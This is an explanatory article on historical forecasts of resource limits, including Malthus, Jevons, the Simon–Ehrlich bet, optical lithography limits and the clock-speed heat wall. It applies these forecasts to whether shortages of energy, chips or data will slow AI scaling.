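# Predicted resource limits in computing, and whether scarcity of energy, chips and data slows AI

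## Malthus's argument and its form in computing

Computing depends on chips, electricity, cooling, materials and the money to buy them. Since the 1970s, engineers and analysts have repeatedly forecast that one of these would run short and that progress would then slow or stop. Manufacturers got past many of the predicted limits, but a few proved real. Similar forecasts are now made about artificial intelligence (AI). Developers have improved AI systems largely by using more computation each year, and some forecasters expect a shortage of power, chips or training text to end that growth. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, applied the same reasoning to population and food in 1798.

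### Basic terms

*Compute* means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware capacity to do it. Analysts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. They often count a company's hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. These chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly.

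A *training run* fits one model to data on a cluster of chips. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Developers pay for training once and for inference every time the model is used. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the language model BLOOMz-7B would have to answer about 590 million times before inference had used as much energy as training. Popular services exceed such totals, so a limit on training runs is separate from a limit on the use of AI.

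*Power capacity* is the most electricity a site can draw at once, in megawatts or gigawatts, and *electricity use* is the energy it consumes over time, in terawatt-hours. By Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures, the 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drew at most 1.7 kilowatts each with cooling, or 27.2 megawatts together. Thirty days at that draw would use about 0.02 terawatt-hours. A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still lack the capacity to supply one more site when demand peaks.

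### The argument of 1798

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as the American population had. He assumed that food production would grow every 25 years by a fixed amount equal to the harvest of his day, which he thought generous. Britain then had about seven million people. After a century at these rates, it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million, leaving 77 million with nothing. After 225 years, the ratio of people to food would be 512 to 10.

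In Malthus's account, food production could increase forever, but only by equal additions. These are a shrinking percentage of the total (100% in the first period, 50% in the second, 33% in the third), so anything that grows at a constant percentage rate eventually overtakes the food supply. He expected shortages to come in cycles rather than as a sudden stop. When food for seven million has to feed seven and a half or eight million, wages fall, food prices rise and people put off marriage. Cheap labor then leads farmers to clear and manure more land until food catches up, and the cycle begins again. So even in the original argument, scarcity acts through prices and leads to new supply.

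ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post by a historian of Rome, grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but rejects the premises. Malthus extrapolated from the start of a population surge that societies go through once. World population should peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many. The historian accepts that pre-industrial societies had what he calls "Malthusian interactions", such as the pressure on wages before the Black Death and their rise afterwards. But he finds no lasting trap, because new techniques, trade and investment in things like mills tended to raise the number of people a society could support before it reached the old limit. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, is more favorable to Malthus about the past. His *Predictions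 of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* accepts that the assumption about food held up to 1798 and failed just as Malthus wrote it down.

People make the same argument about AI in nearly the same words. *The Energy-Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay by the investor Primary, argues that demand for compute grows exponentially while energy infrastructure grows linearly, because permits, manufacturing and construction hold it back. The claim that infrastructure grows linearly is a claim about how builders behave, and Malthus went wrong in making the equivalent claim about farmers.

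### Time to a ceiling

Let D be present demand, K the ceiling and g the continuous rate at which demand grows. Demand reaches a fixed ceiling after

T = ln(K/D) / g

years. If the ceiling itself grows at rate h, the gap closes only at the difference between the two rates:

T = ln(K/D) / (g − h)

If h is at least as large as g, demand never arrives.

Suppose demand grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of training compute between 2010 and 2022, so the exponential growth rate g is ln 4, or about 1.39. A forecaster who underestimates the ceiling by a factor of ten will then predict the date ln 10 / ln 4, or 1.7 years, too early. If demand grew 3.5% a year, the same mistake would make the date 67 years too early. When growth is fast, even a large error in the ceiling changes the predicted date only slightly, which is a fair argument for people who predict a limit for AI.

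Doubters can lean on the denominator. Take a ceiling one hundred times present demand, with demand again growing fourfold a year:

| What the ceiling does each year | Years until demand reaches it |
|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 3.3 |
| Doubles | 6.6 |
| Triples | 16 |
| Quadruples | Never |

A modest error in h can therefore matter more than a huge error in K, and h is usually harder to know because it depends on inventions and investments that nobody has made yet. Once demand reaches a ceiling that doubles every year, its growth slows substantially, from fourfold to twofold a year, but does not stop.

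Malthus considered one resource, but a training run needs several at once, each with its own K and h. Growth slows when it reaches the first of these limits. The input whose shortage limits growth at a given time is the *binding constraint*. When suppliers relieve that shortage, growth resumes until another input runs short.

### How ceilings move, and why savings can raise demand

A resource limit can rise through efficiency, substitution, new supply or higher spending, and Crawford gives examples of each. Producing a unit of copper now takes sixteen times as much rock as in 1900 because the ore is poorer, but miners have become about sixteen times more efficient and the price has stayed mostly flat. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps. The US Geological Survey projected in 1909 that American oil output would reach zero around 1935, but drillers then found the great fields of Oklahoma and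 Texas. When buyers pay more, reserves grow even without new discoveries, because "proven reserves" include only deposits that are profitable at current prices and with current methods. Crawford is arguing a case and mostly picks successes, though he mentions silphium, a plant the Romans evidently used up.

In computing, efficiency has two parts. *Hardware efficiency* is the number of calculations a chip performs per unit of energy. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance falls over time. Gains in either let developers do more with the same power supply.

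Efficiency can also raise demand. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power would lead industry to use more of it. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes him calling the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas". Economists call this the *rebound effect*, or the Jevons paradox. Whether total coal use rises depends on how much more work buyers get from the engines. If engines become twice as efficient, coal use rises by half when buyers use them for three times as much work, but falls by a quarter when they use them for only one and a half times as much.

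*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to automated evaluation, warns against treating it as a law, because the outcome depends on how demand responds, on substitutes and on the other costs of using the cheaper thing. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that data centers' workload grew 340% while their energy use grew 20–70%, so efficiency offset most of the growth but not all of it. S&P Global, the financial data company, reports that Google cut the energy used per prompt to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year. Total energy for such prompts still rises if people and programs send more than 33 times as many, and S&P Global expects efficiency to increase consumption. In the formula, an efficiency gain raises h and the rebound raises g, so the date moves less than it would from the gain alone.

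### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 two American academics bet on whether such adjustments would keep ahead of demand. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to deplete the earth's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected high prices to come back down because people would respond by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), with $200 on each, and the loser was to pay the change in their inflation-adjusted price over ten years. By 1990 all five had become cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*.

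The result depended a good deal on the starting date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year interval between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets. In 25-year bets, he would have won 59.5%. These intervals overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades, so the margin is weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scored each metal decade by decade and found a roughly even split. HumanProgress measured prices in hours of blue-collar work instead of dollars, and on that basis Simon wins 54.2% of the time. But this measures affordability, and rising wages can make a metal easier to afford even if its price doesn't fall.

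Simon's position holds up better over a century than over a decade. Our World in Data finds that real prices of the five metals are not much different from 1900, although annual production of copper has risen 40-fold and of nickel 250-fold. Supply did respond to demand, but prices stayed high for long stretches along the way. Simon also turned down a second wager, which Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered in 1995 on a list of other indicators. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won the first decade, judging by the indicators that can be measured. The time scale matters for AI because a shortage that suppliers take fifteen years to fix would span many generations of AI models, even if it had no lasting effect on prices over a century.

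### Limits to Growth

Ehrlich's prices were a crude measure of a worry that *The Limits to Growth* had stated more carefully in 1972. The report, by a group at MIT, used a computer model in which population, industry, farming and pollution affect one another. It concluded that growth would meet the planet's limits within a hundred years and then give way to a steep decline, unless societies first settled into a stable equilibrium. The report added a feedback to Malthus's argument. Growth can damage the resources that support it, so that K falls while D rises. Demand then overshoots and afterwards drops below the level it could have sustained. In the formula, this corresponds to a negative h.

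Crawford objects that the model left out continuing technical progress and treated each improvement as a one-time change. The group warned of "a desperate land shortage" before 2000 if each person went on needing as much farmland, but cereal yields have since doubled. This is a strong objection to the numbers, but it does not rule out the feedback. The main forecast also remains open, because the group placed the collapse somewhere in the 21st century. Bhardwaj and colleagues think a 30-year update showed the model to be robust in general outline.

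They also apply the theory to AI. Their paper describes six barriers to further scaling: diminishing returns, exhausted training data, poor returns on investment, energy shortages, accountability for environmental damage and organized public resistance. They judge that the industry currently acts on only three of these limits: performance, data and energy. Overshoot and collapse could happen in two ways. AI-generated text could spoil the stock of human writing that future models need, or the expansion of data centers could degrade ecosystems on a global scale. The first fits the theory better, because AI's growth would directly lower the limit on how far AI can grow. The second would mainly harm others, and according to the paper, such harms do not yet feed back into AI's growth.

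The paper's diagrams show which quantities affect which others, but not by how much, so they can't be used to predict a date. The paper also quotes a projection that training runs in 2030 will be 5,000 times the scale of Llama 3.1's but only 24 times as power-efficient, and so will need about 200 times the power. In this projection g exceeds h, which implies a collapse only if the search for power also reduces the supply.

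### Four kinds of limit

Forecasters use the word "limit" for quite different situations, and a claim that scarcity *reliably brakes* AI needs different evidence in each.

A *hard limit* is a physical limit that no amount of spending can raise within a given technology. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues that binary switches packed as densely as possible, each using the theoretical minimum of energy, would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimeter. The sun's surface emits about 6,000 watts over the same area. The need to remove heat therefore limits density, however efficient the switches become. Such a limit reliably constrains one design, but it would slow AI only if it also applied to every other way of doing the same calculation, including buying more chips and floor space.

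Cumulative use determines how long a *finite stock* lasts. Points of Inflection's *the coal question* (2012) puts Britain's recoverable coal in Jevons's day at about 85 billion tons and annual use at 85 million, enough for 1,000 years at constant use. If use kept growing at 3.5% a year, as was usual then, the coal would last ln(1 + gS/D)/g years, or about 104, where S is the stock, D is initial annual use and g is the growth rate. A finite stock reliably slows growth if nothing can replace it in time, and Jevons wrongly concluded that nothing could replace coal. In *The Coal Question*, he considered and rejected wind, water, tides, timber and peat, and dismissed petroleum as scarcer and less certain than coal. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) credits him with foreseeing the decline of British coal, and output did fall. Crawford replies that it fell as part of a shift to oil and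 gas, and that Britain was a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s.

A *supply lag* is a shortage that lasts until new production or construction is finished. S&P Global puts the wait for a grid connection at more than six years in the busiest American markets. If demand doubles every year and a utility takes six years to build the capacity needed today, that capacity will meet only one sixty-fourth of demand when it is ready. In the meantime, growth slows to the pace of construction. A lag can slow growth sharply and still be temporary, so shortages would slow growth reliably only if each round of building ended with the next shortage already in place.

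The mildest case is a *price rise*, and Jevons thought of coal largely in this way. In the preface to his second edition, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and expected fuel to become expensive but never run out. A higher price slows growth only where buyers decide that another unit is not worth the price. For an AI developer, that decision depends on what additional compute earns, so the same electricity price can stop one company from building while a more profitable one continues.

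## The predicted end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, a method called *optical lithography*. In 1977, industry experts began to say it was close to its limit, which they put at features of about 1.4 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). By 2010, it could print features of 38 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), about 37 times smaller. The forecasters had used a sound formula, but most of the numbers they put into it later changed. The improvements also became increasingly expensive, and the technology that replaced it for the smallest features arrived 13 years later than its developers had planned.

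### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker coats a silicon disc, called a *wafer*, with a light-sensitive chemical, the *resist*. A machine shines light through a *mask*, a template of the circuit, and a lens projects the image onto the resist. The chipmaker strips away the exposed resist and uses the pattern that remains to control where to add or remove material. In the early 1990s, making one chip could take twenty rounds of this process. Smaller patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, onto the same piece of silicon.

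Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so very fine patterns blur. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

*Wavelength* is the distance between successive peaks of the light wave. *Numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect and focus, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The factor *k1* covers everything else that affects sharpness, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the light striking it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, gives 0.25 as the physical limit of k1. That limit applies to a single exposure.

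| Equipment | k1 | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s, mercury lamp | 0.8 | 436 nm | 0.28 | About 1,250 nm (1.2 micrometers) |
| Immersion lithography | 0.28 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet light | 0.32 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |

The first row gives the wavelength and aperture of a machine that the American firm GCA began to sell in 1978, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)*. Halving the wavelength halves the smallest feature the machine can print, if nothing else changes. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths than visible or ultraviolet light, so they looked like the natural successors.

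### The calculation of 1977

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994; published in *Research Policy* in 1995), Rebecca Henderson reconstructed the forecasters' reasoning from trade journals and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. She found that they took k1 to be about 1.0 and thought numerical aperture could not rise above about 0.167.

The limit on aperture came partly from *depth of focus*, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

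depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Here k2 is about 0.5. A wider lens prints finer detail, but its depth of focus shrinks with the square of the aperture. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, to leave room for error. When the one is exactly three times the other, the wavelength cancels out:

numerical aperture = k2 / (3 × k1) = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167

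A wider lens therefore seemed useless, and only a shorter wavelength would help. The machines of the day used 436 nanometers, which on these assumptions gave features of 2.6 micrometers. Experts doubted that they could go below about 240 nanometers, and 240 / 0.167 gives the famous limit of 1.44 micrometers. (Henderson calls this wavelength the "i-line" of the mercury lamp, which ASML puts at 365 nanometers.)

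### Why the estimate failed

The figure of 0.167 suited the machines that dominated the market between 1974 and 1980, which used mirrors to scan the image of the mask across the wafer. Those mirrors were very hard to make with a larger aperture. Machines with glass lenses could have larger apertures, and GCA's 1978 model already reached 0.28. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made large lenses much better than people had thought possible. Chipmakers also learned to work with less room for error. By the early 1990s, they accepted a depth of focus about equal to the size of the smallest feature, which allowed apertures as large as 0.50. Better resists and tighter process control brought k1 down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in more controlled conditions.

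According to Henderson, the supposed limit of optical lithography fell at least three times in about fifteen years, from 1.4 micrometers to about 0.9, then 0.5 and then 0.2. In the early 1990s, experts thought the technology would reach its limit at 0.2 micrometers within three or four years, but that forecast also failed. The trade press was no more cautious, and in 1982 *Semiconductor International* ran an article entitled "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir".

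Henderson argues that people who had spent years refining one design came to treat its current performance as an absolute limit. They knew the lenses, the resists and their customers' habits so well that they no longer noticed they were making assumptions about them. She adds that such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies move their research money to the expected successor. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, the 1977 limit would have looked like a correct deduction from physics. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but optical lithography kept improving anyway.

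The study covers a single technology already known for outlasting predictions of its end, so we can't use it to estimate how often expert limits fail in general. It does show a weakness that other forecasts may share. The formula came from physics, but the ceiling on aperture mostly reflected the equipment and working practices of 1977.

### Moore's law and Moore's doubts

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975. That year he lowered the expected rate to one doubling every two years. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* stresses that he was forecasting the cheapest design rather than the largest number of components that would fit. The law can therefore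 fail for lack of money even if engineers can still make transistors smaller.

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a talk to lithography engineers, Moore (1995) doubted that conventional optics would work at 0.18 micrometers and saw no way for it to go further. He admitted that he and others had said the same about one micrometer. This time, he thought, the obstacle was the materials, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths that the next steps would need. He was right that absorption would be a problem, and it later caused a lot of trouble, but optical machines still came to print features nearly five times smaller than 0.18 micrometers.

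Moore also worried about cost. When Intel opened in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years of his talk. New factories already cost more than $2 billion. Chip sales could not keep pace for long, because on their existing trend they would equal the world's output by the middle of the 21st century. He concluded that "financial realities" would come to control the rate of progress.

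A thousandfold rise in the price of a lithography machine had not stopped progress before, and Moore's figures help explain why. Machines handled about as many wafers per hour in 1995 as in 1968, but each wafer had 16 times the area, and shrinking features from 10 micrometers to 0.25 fit 1,600 times as many into the same area. The price of the machine per feature printed therefore fell about 25-fold. Manufacturers could bear rising costs as long as features kept shrinking fast enough.

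### How the floor moved

Engineers improved all three terms of the resolution formula. *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, gives their values for the two decades up to 2010, which are enough to calculate how much each term contributed.

| | About 1990 | 2010 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 365 nm | 193 nm | 1.9-fold |
| Numerical aperture | 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.7-fold |
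| k1 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 2.6-fold |
| Smallest feature (from the formula) | 511 nm | 39 nm | 13-fold |

Wavelength, the term the forecasters of 1977 had relied on, contributed the least. Manufacturers shortened it by replacing mercury lamps with lasers, first at 248 nanometers and then at 193. ASML's *Light and lasers* explains that these lasers use gases such as argon and fluorine, which don't normally combine. An electric jolt briefly joins their atoms into molecules that give off ultraviolet light.

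The gains in k1 came from many smaller techniques. A *phase-shift mask* delays the light passing through some of its openings by half a wavelength, so that light from neighboring openings cancels in the gap between them and leaves a sharper edge. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* also describes shining light onto the mask at an angle, and simulating the blurring in advance so that engineers can distort the mask to make the printed pattern come out right.

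Larger lenses raised the numerical aperture for years, but it can't exceed 1 in air. In 2003, ASML got past that limit by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water, a technique called *immersion lithography*. In water, 193-nanometer light has a wavelength of about 134 nanometers. By then, manufacturers had spent years preparing machines for 157-nanometer light, which needed lenses made from large, nearly perfect crystals of calcium fluoride. They dropped that project and used water instead.

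Harry Levinson, who chaired the American lithography group for the industry's official roadmap, predicted in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002) that the 45-nanometer generation would need a successor to optical lithography, unless an invention significantly changed how engineers practiced it. Immersion was such an invention, and by 2010 factories were making 45-nanometer chips with optical lithography.

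At that point k1 was 0.27, very close to its floor of 0.25. This floor is a hard limit on a single exposure, and with water and 193-nanometer light it corresponds to a resolution of about 36 nanometers. Chipmakers got around it with *multiple patterning*. They print half of the lines in one step and the lines between them in another, or they double the number of lines by depositing material along both sides of each printed line. Optics & Photonics News reports an effective k1 of 0.15 for the second method, equivalent to 21 nanometers. Chipmakers could therefore print finer lines by paying for more steps, even though the physical limit on a single exposure stayed the same.

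### The successors that failed and the one that came late

X-ray lithography never reached mass production. According to SemiWiki, it needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, to produce the X-rays. It also needed thin-membrane masks the same size as the final circuit, whereas optical masks could be several times larger and so were easier to make. Its developers also assumed that optical lithography would not get below 0.25 micrometers. As optics improved, X-ray machines had to print smaller features to compete. Developers had designed the first machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometers, but by the time Henderson wrote, the target was about 0.1.

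Electron beams could draw extremely fine lines, but only one at a time, while light printed a whole pattern at once. Optics & Photonics News put the newer electron-beam machines at five to seven wafers an hour in 2010, compared with 200 for optical machines.

*Extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) lithography eventually succeeded. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so close to X-rays that researchers at first called it "soft X-ray" lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s and presented them to a skeptical audience in 1986. ASML started its own program in 1997. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, quotes the company's technology chief, Jos Benschop, saying he once expected volume production in 2006. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019.

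Much of the difficulty came from the absorption Moore had described. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so ASML had to put the whole optical path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The company expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but its partner ZEISS solved that problem fairly early. The light source took much longer. A laser has to hit each droplet of molten tin twice to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light, and it has to repeat this 50,000 times a second. ASML needed 250 watts of this light to process 125 wafers an hour, but for years its sources produced far less than it had promised customers. The first pre-production machine was running at Samsung in 2010, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019.

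Multiple patterning allowed progress to continue while EUV was delayed, but chipmakers had no other successor to optical lithography ready if EUV had failed. VerWey (2024) notes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of the most advanced AI chips now depend on EUV, and that only ASML supplies the machines.

Some predictions that optical lithography would last were also wrong. In 2010, Optics & Photonics News suggested that a simplified form of 157-nanometer lithography, combined with double patterning, could take the industry to 11 nanometers by 2022. Chipmakers instead adopted EUV for their most critical layers.

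### Rising costs and slower gains

An optical machine cost more than $40 million in 2010. The Chip Letter gives a reported price of $275 million for the newest type of EUV machine, which ASML first shipped to Intel around the end of 2023. That is about 23 times the $12 million that alarmed Moore. The cost of a new factory has doubled every four years, a pattern engineers call *Rock's law* after the Intel investor Arthur Rock.

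The effect of such costs on progress depends on how fast transistor density grows. Suppose a new plant costs twice as much as one built four years earlier and processes the same number of wafers. If transistors per wafer double every two years, the new plant makes four times as many transistors, and its cost per transistor halves. If they double only every four years, the cost per transistor stays the same.

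Multiple patterning pushed the industry toward that second case. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour finishes 100 when every wafer needs two exposures, so the machine cost per layer doubles. Even if density doubles too, that layer costs as much per transistor as before. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* describes the law as "on life support" since multiple patterning began. EUV eased the problem by replacing several exposures with one, but its machines are far more expensive.

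Chipmakers rarely publish what a transistor costs them, and their executives disagree in public about how far the gains have slowed. In September 2022, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead and Pat Gelsinger of Intel called it "alive and well". Both had a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia was selling expensive chips and Intel was selling its ability to manufacture them. Performance is less disputed. *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022), published by ASML, which has reason to be optimistic, says that chip performance has improved more slowly since about the mid-2000s. It says transistors kept shrinking at the same pace, but their small size began to interfere with how they work.

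### Leading-edge scaling in 2026

Chipmakers can still shrink their circuits in 2026. ASML's latest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which at a k1 of 0.32 shrinks the smallest feature from 13 nanometers to about 8. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* says the company designed these machines for the "2-nanometer" generation of processors and several later ones. Names like "2-nanometer" no longer match any dimension on the chip. The Chip Letter cites a roadmap in which the wires of a "5-nanometer" chip repeat every 36 nanometers, so a wire and the gap beside it average 18 nanometers each.

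One can repeat the 1977 calculation with current numbers. At a k1 of 0.25, the new machines can print about 6 nanometers in one exposure. ASML expected in 2022 that resolution would improve by a factor of two roughly every six years. At that rate, wires that measured 18 nanometers in 2020 would reach this limit around 2030. Multiple patterning could postpone that date, as it did before, and so could an invention nobody has planned for.

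But the formula now leaves much less room for improvement. Between the values assumed in 1977 and the limits engineers later approached or reached, k1 could fall fourfold and aperture could rise eightfold, a combined gain of about 32-fold at the same wavelength. Today k1 can fall only from about 0.32 to 0.25, and aperture can't exceed 1 in a vacuum, so together they can add at most a factor of about 2.3. A shorter wavelength would help, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported from the industry's SPIE conference that proposals for light beyond EUV, and for printing with helium atoms, still lack most of the equipment they would need.

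Chipmakers can also add transistors without making them smaller. Memory makers had stacked 176 layers of storage cells on one chip by 2022 and were planning more than 600 by about 2030. Stacking is harder for processors, which give off much more heat.

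## Heat and the end of rising clock speeds

A processor works in steps, and its *clock speed* is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's 8088 chip of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz, or 5 million steps a second. By 2004, Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (3.8 billion), more than 750 times as fast, as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. The rise then almost stopped. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip released in 2024, reaches 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. At the earlier pace of about 30% a year, chips would have passed 50 gigahertz by 2014.

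Engineers had warned that heat would end the rise in clock speeds, and this time they were right. But computers kept improving in other ways, and neural networks could use those improvements better than most software.

### Why smaller transistors did not run hotter

A transistor switches by filling or draining a small store of electric charge. The size of that store, per volt, is its *capacitance*. The power that a chip spends on switching is

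switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

*Activity* is the share of the circuits that switch in a given step, and frequency is the clock speed. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves the most power.

In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published rules for shrinking a transistor without producing more heat per unit of area. The designer reduces the voltage by the same factor as the transistor's length, width and insulation thickness. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that without this scaling, chipmakers could not have kept adding transistors, because the chips would eventually have melted.

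In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) calculated the effects of a typical chip generation, in which every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its old size. The smaller transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 43% faster.

| After one generation (old value = 1) | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage² | 0.49 | 1 |
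| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power of the circuit | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area of the circuit | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

If voltage falls as transistors shrink, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, and gives off no more heat than the previous generation. The heat from each square centimeter doubles every generation if voltage stays constant.

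Chipmakers followed these rules only loosely. Borkar, who ran Intel's research on low-power circuits, found that the company held voltage constant until features reached 0.8 micrometers and only then began to lower it. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the Pentium of 1993 ran at 5 volts and the first Pentium 4 at 1.7. That drop cut the energy of each switching event almost ninefold, and smaller capacitance cut it further. But power kept rising because Intel made each new chip about 25% larger and doubled the clock speed every generation, partly by dividing the work into smaller steps, when the rules called for a 43% increase. Chips with 0.6-micrometer features already gave off more heat per square centimeter than a kitchen hot plate.

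### Leakage

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the amount depends on its *threshold voltage*, the voltage at which it turns on. When designers lower a chip's supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistors switch too slowly. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In Borkar's calculation, it rose tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in the threshold at 30°C, and for every 100-millivolt drop at 100°C. In a conventional transistor at room temperature, cutting leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least about 60 millivolts, because the electrons' heat energy determines how many of them get over the barrier that blocks the current.

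Borkar assumed that the threshold voltage would start at 450 millivolts and fall by 15% per generation. The first drop, about 68 millivolts, would raise leakage current fivefold for a given transistor width. New chips also had about 50% more total transistor width, so their leakage current would grow 7.5-fold. Because the supply voltage would also fall, the power lost to leakage would grow about fivefold. If that loss started at 1% of the power a chip uses for switching, it would reach 5% after one generation, 25% after two and 125% after three.

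Thin insulation made the heat problem worse. By 2004, the most critical layers were only five or six atoms thick, and current leaked through them, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Lowering the voltage further would have reduced switching power, but leakage would have offset much of the saving. *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009) showed that voltage and clock speeds both flattened at the 90-nanometer generation. That generation reached the market around 2004.

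Holding clock speeds constant did not fully solve the heat problem. Even at constant voltage and frequency, shrinking transistors to 0.7 times their previous linear dimensions raises power per unit of area by 43%, because capacitance falls less than area does. Designers also had to reduce activity, for example by leaving parts of a chip idle.

### Intel's two forecasts

Intel's engineers predicted the problem. Borkar projected in 1999 that if existing trends continued, a processor's power use would rise from 100 watts to about 2,000 by 2010, or to 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. He recommended smaller chips that would use 100 to 200 watts. In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned a conference of chip engineers that, on the current path, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. He doubted that anyone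 knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001).

Yet Gelsinger's paper for the same talk ends with a prediction that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. In the fact list AnandTech published, Intel had also promised 10 gigahertz at less than 1 volt by 2005. A couple of years later, Design & Reuse reported in *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* that the company still expected 10 to 20 gigahertz by the end of the decade and was designing new transistors to deal with the heat.

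The optimism had some basis, because Intel had underestimated clock speeds before. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalled a similar forecast from 1989, when Intel expected the processor of 2000 to run at just over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz that year, about six times the forecast. Intel's forecast for 2010 turned out at least five times too high. The 1989 forecast was too low because voltage could still be reduced a great deal, and by 2001 most of that reduction had already been made.

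Borkar's warning holds up better than the 1977 lithography forecasts, although nobody ever sold the 2,000-watt processor he described. His warning assumed that existing trends would continue, and he said the industry would have to break them, which it did. Unlike the lithography forecasters, he was also relying on a limit that better equipment could not change much, because it came from the behavior of electrons in a warm transistor.

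### The cancellations of 2004

On May 7, 2004, Semiconductor Digest reported that Intel had dropped Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers. The company was having trouble making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometers and keeping their power use down. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel had brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months. A *New York Times* story, quoted in MacDailyNews's *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), said Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups.

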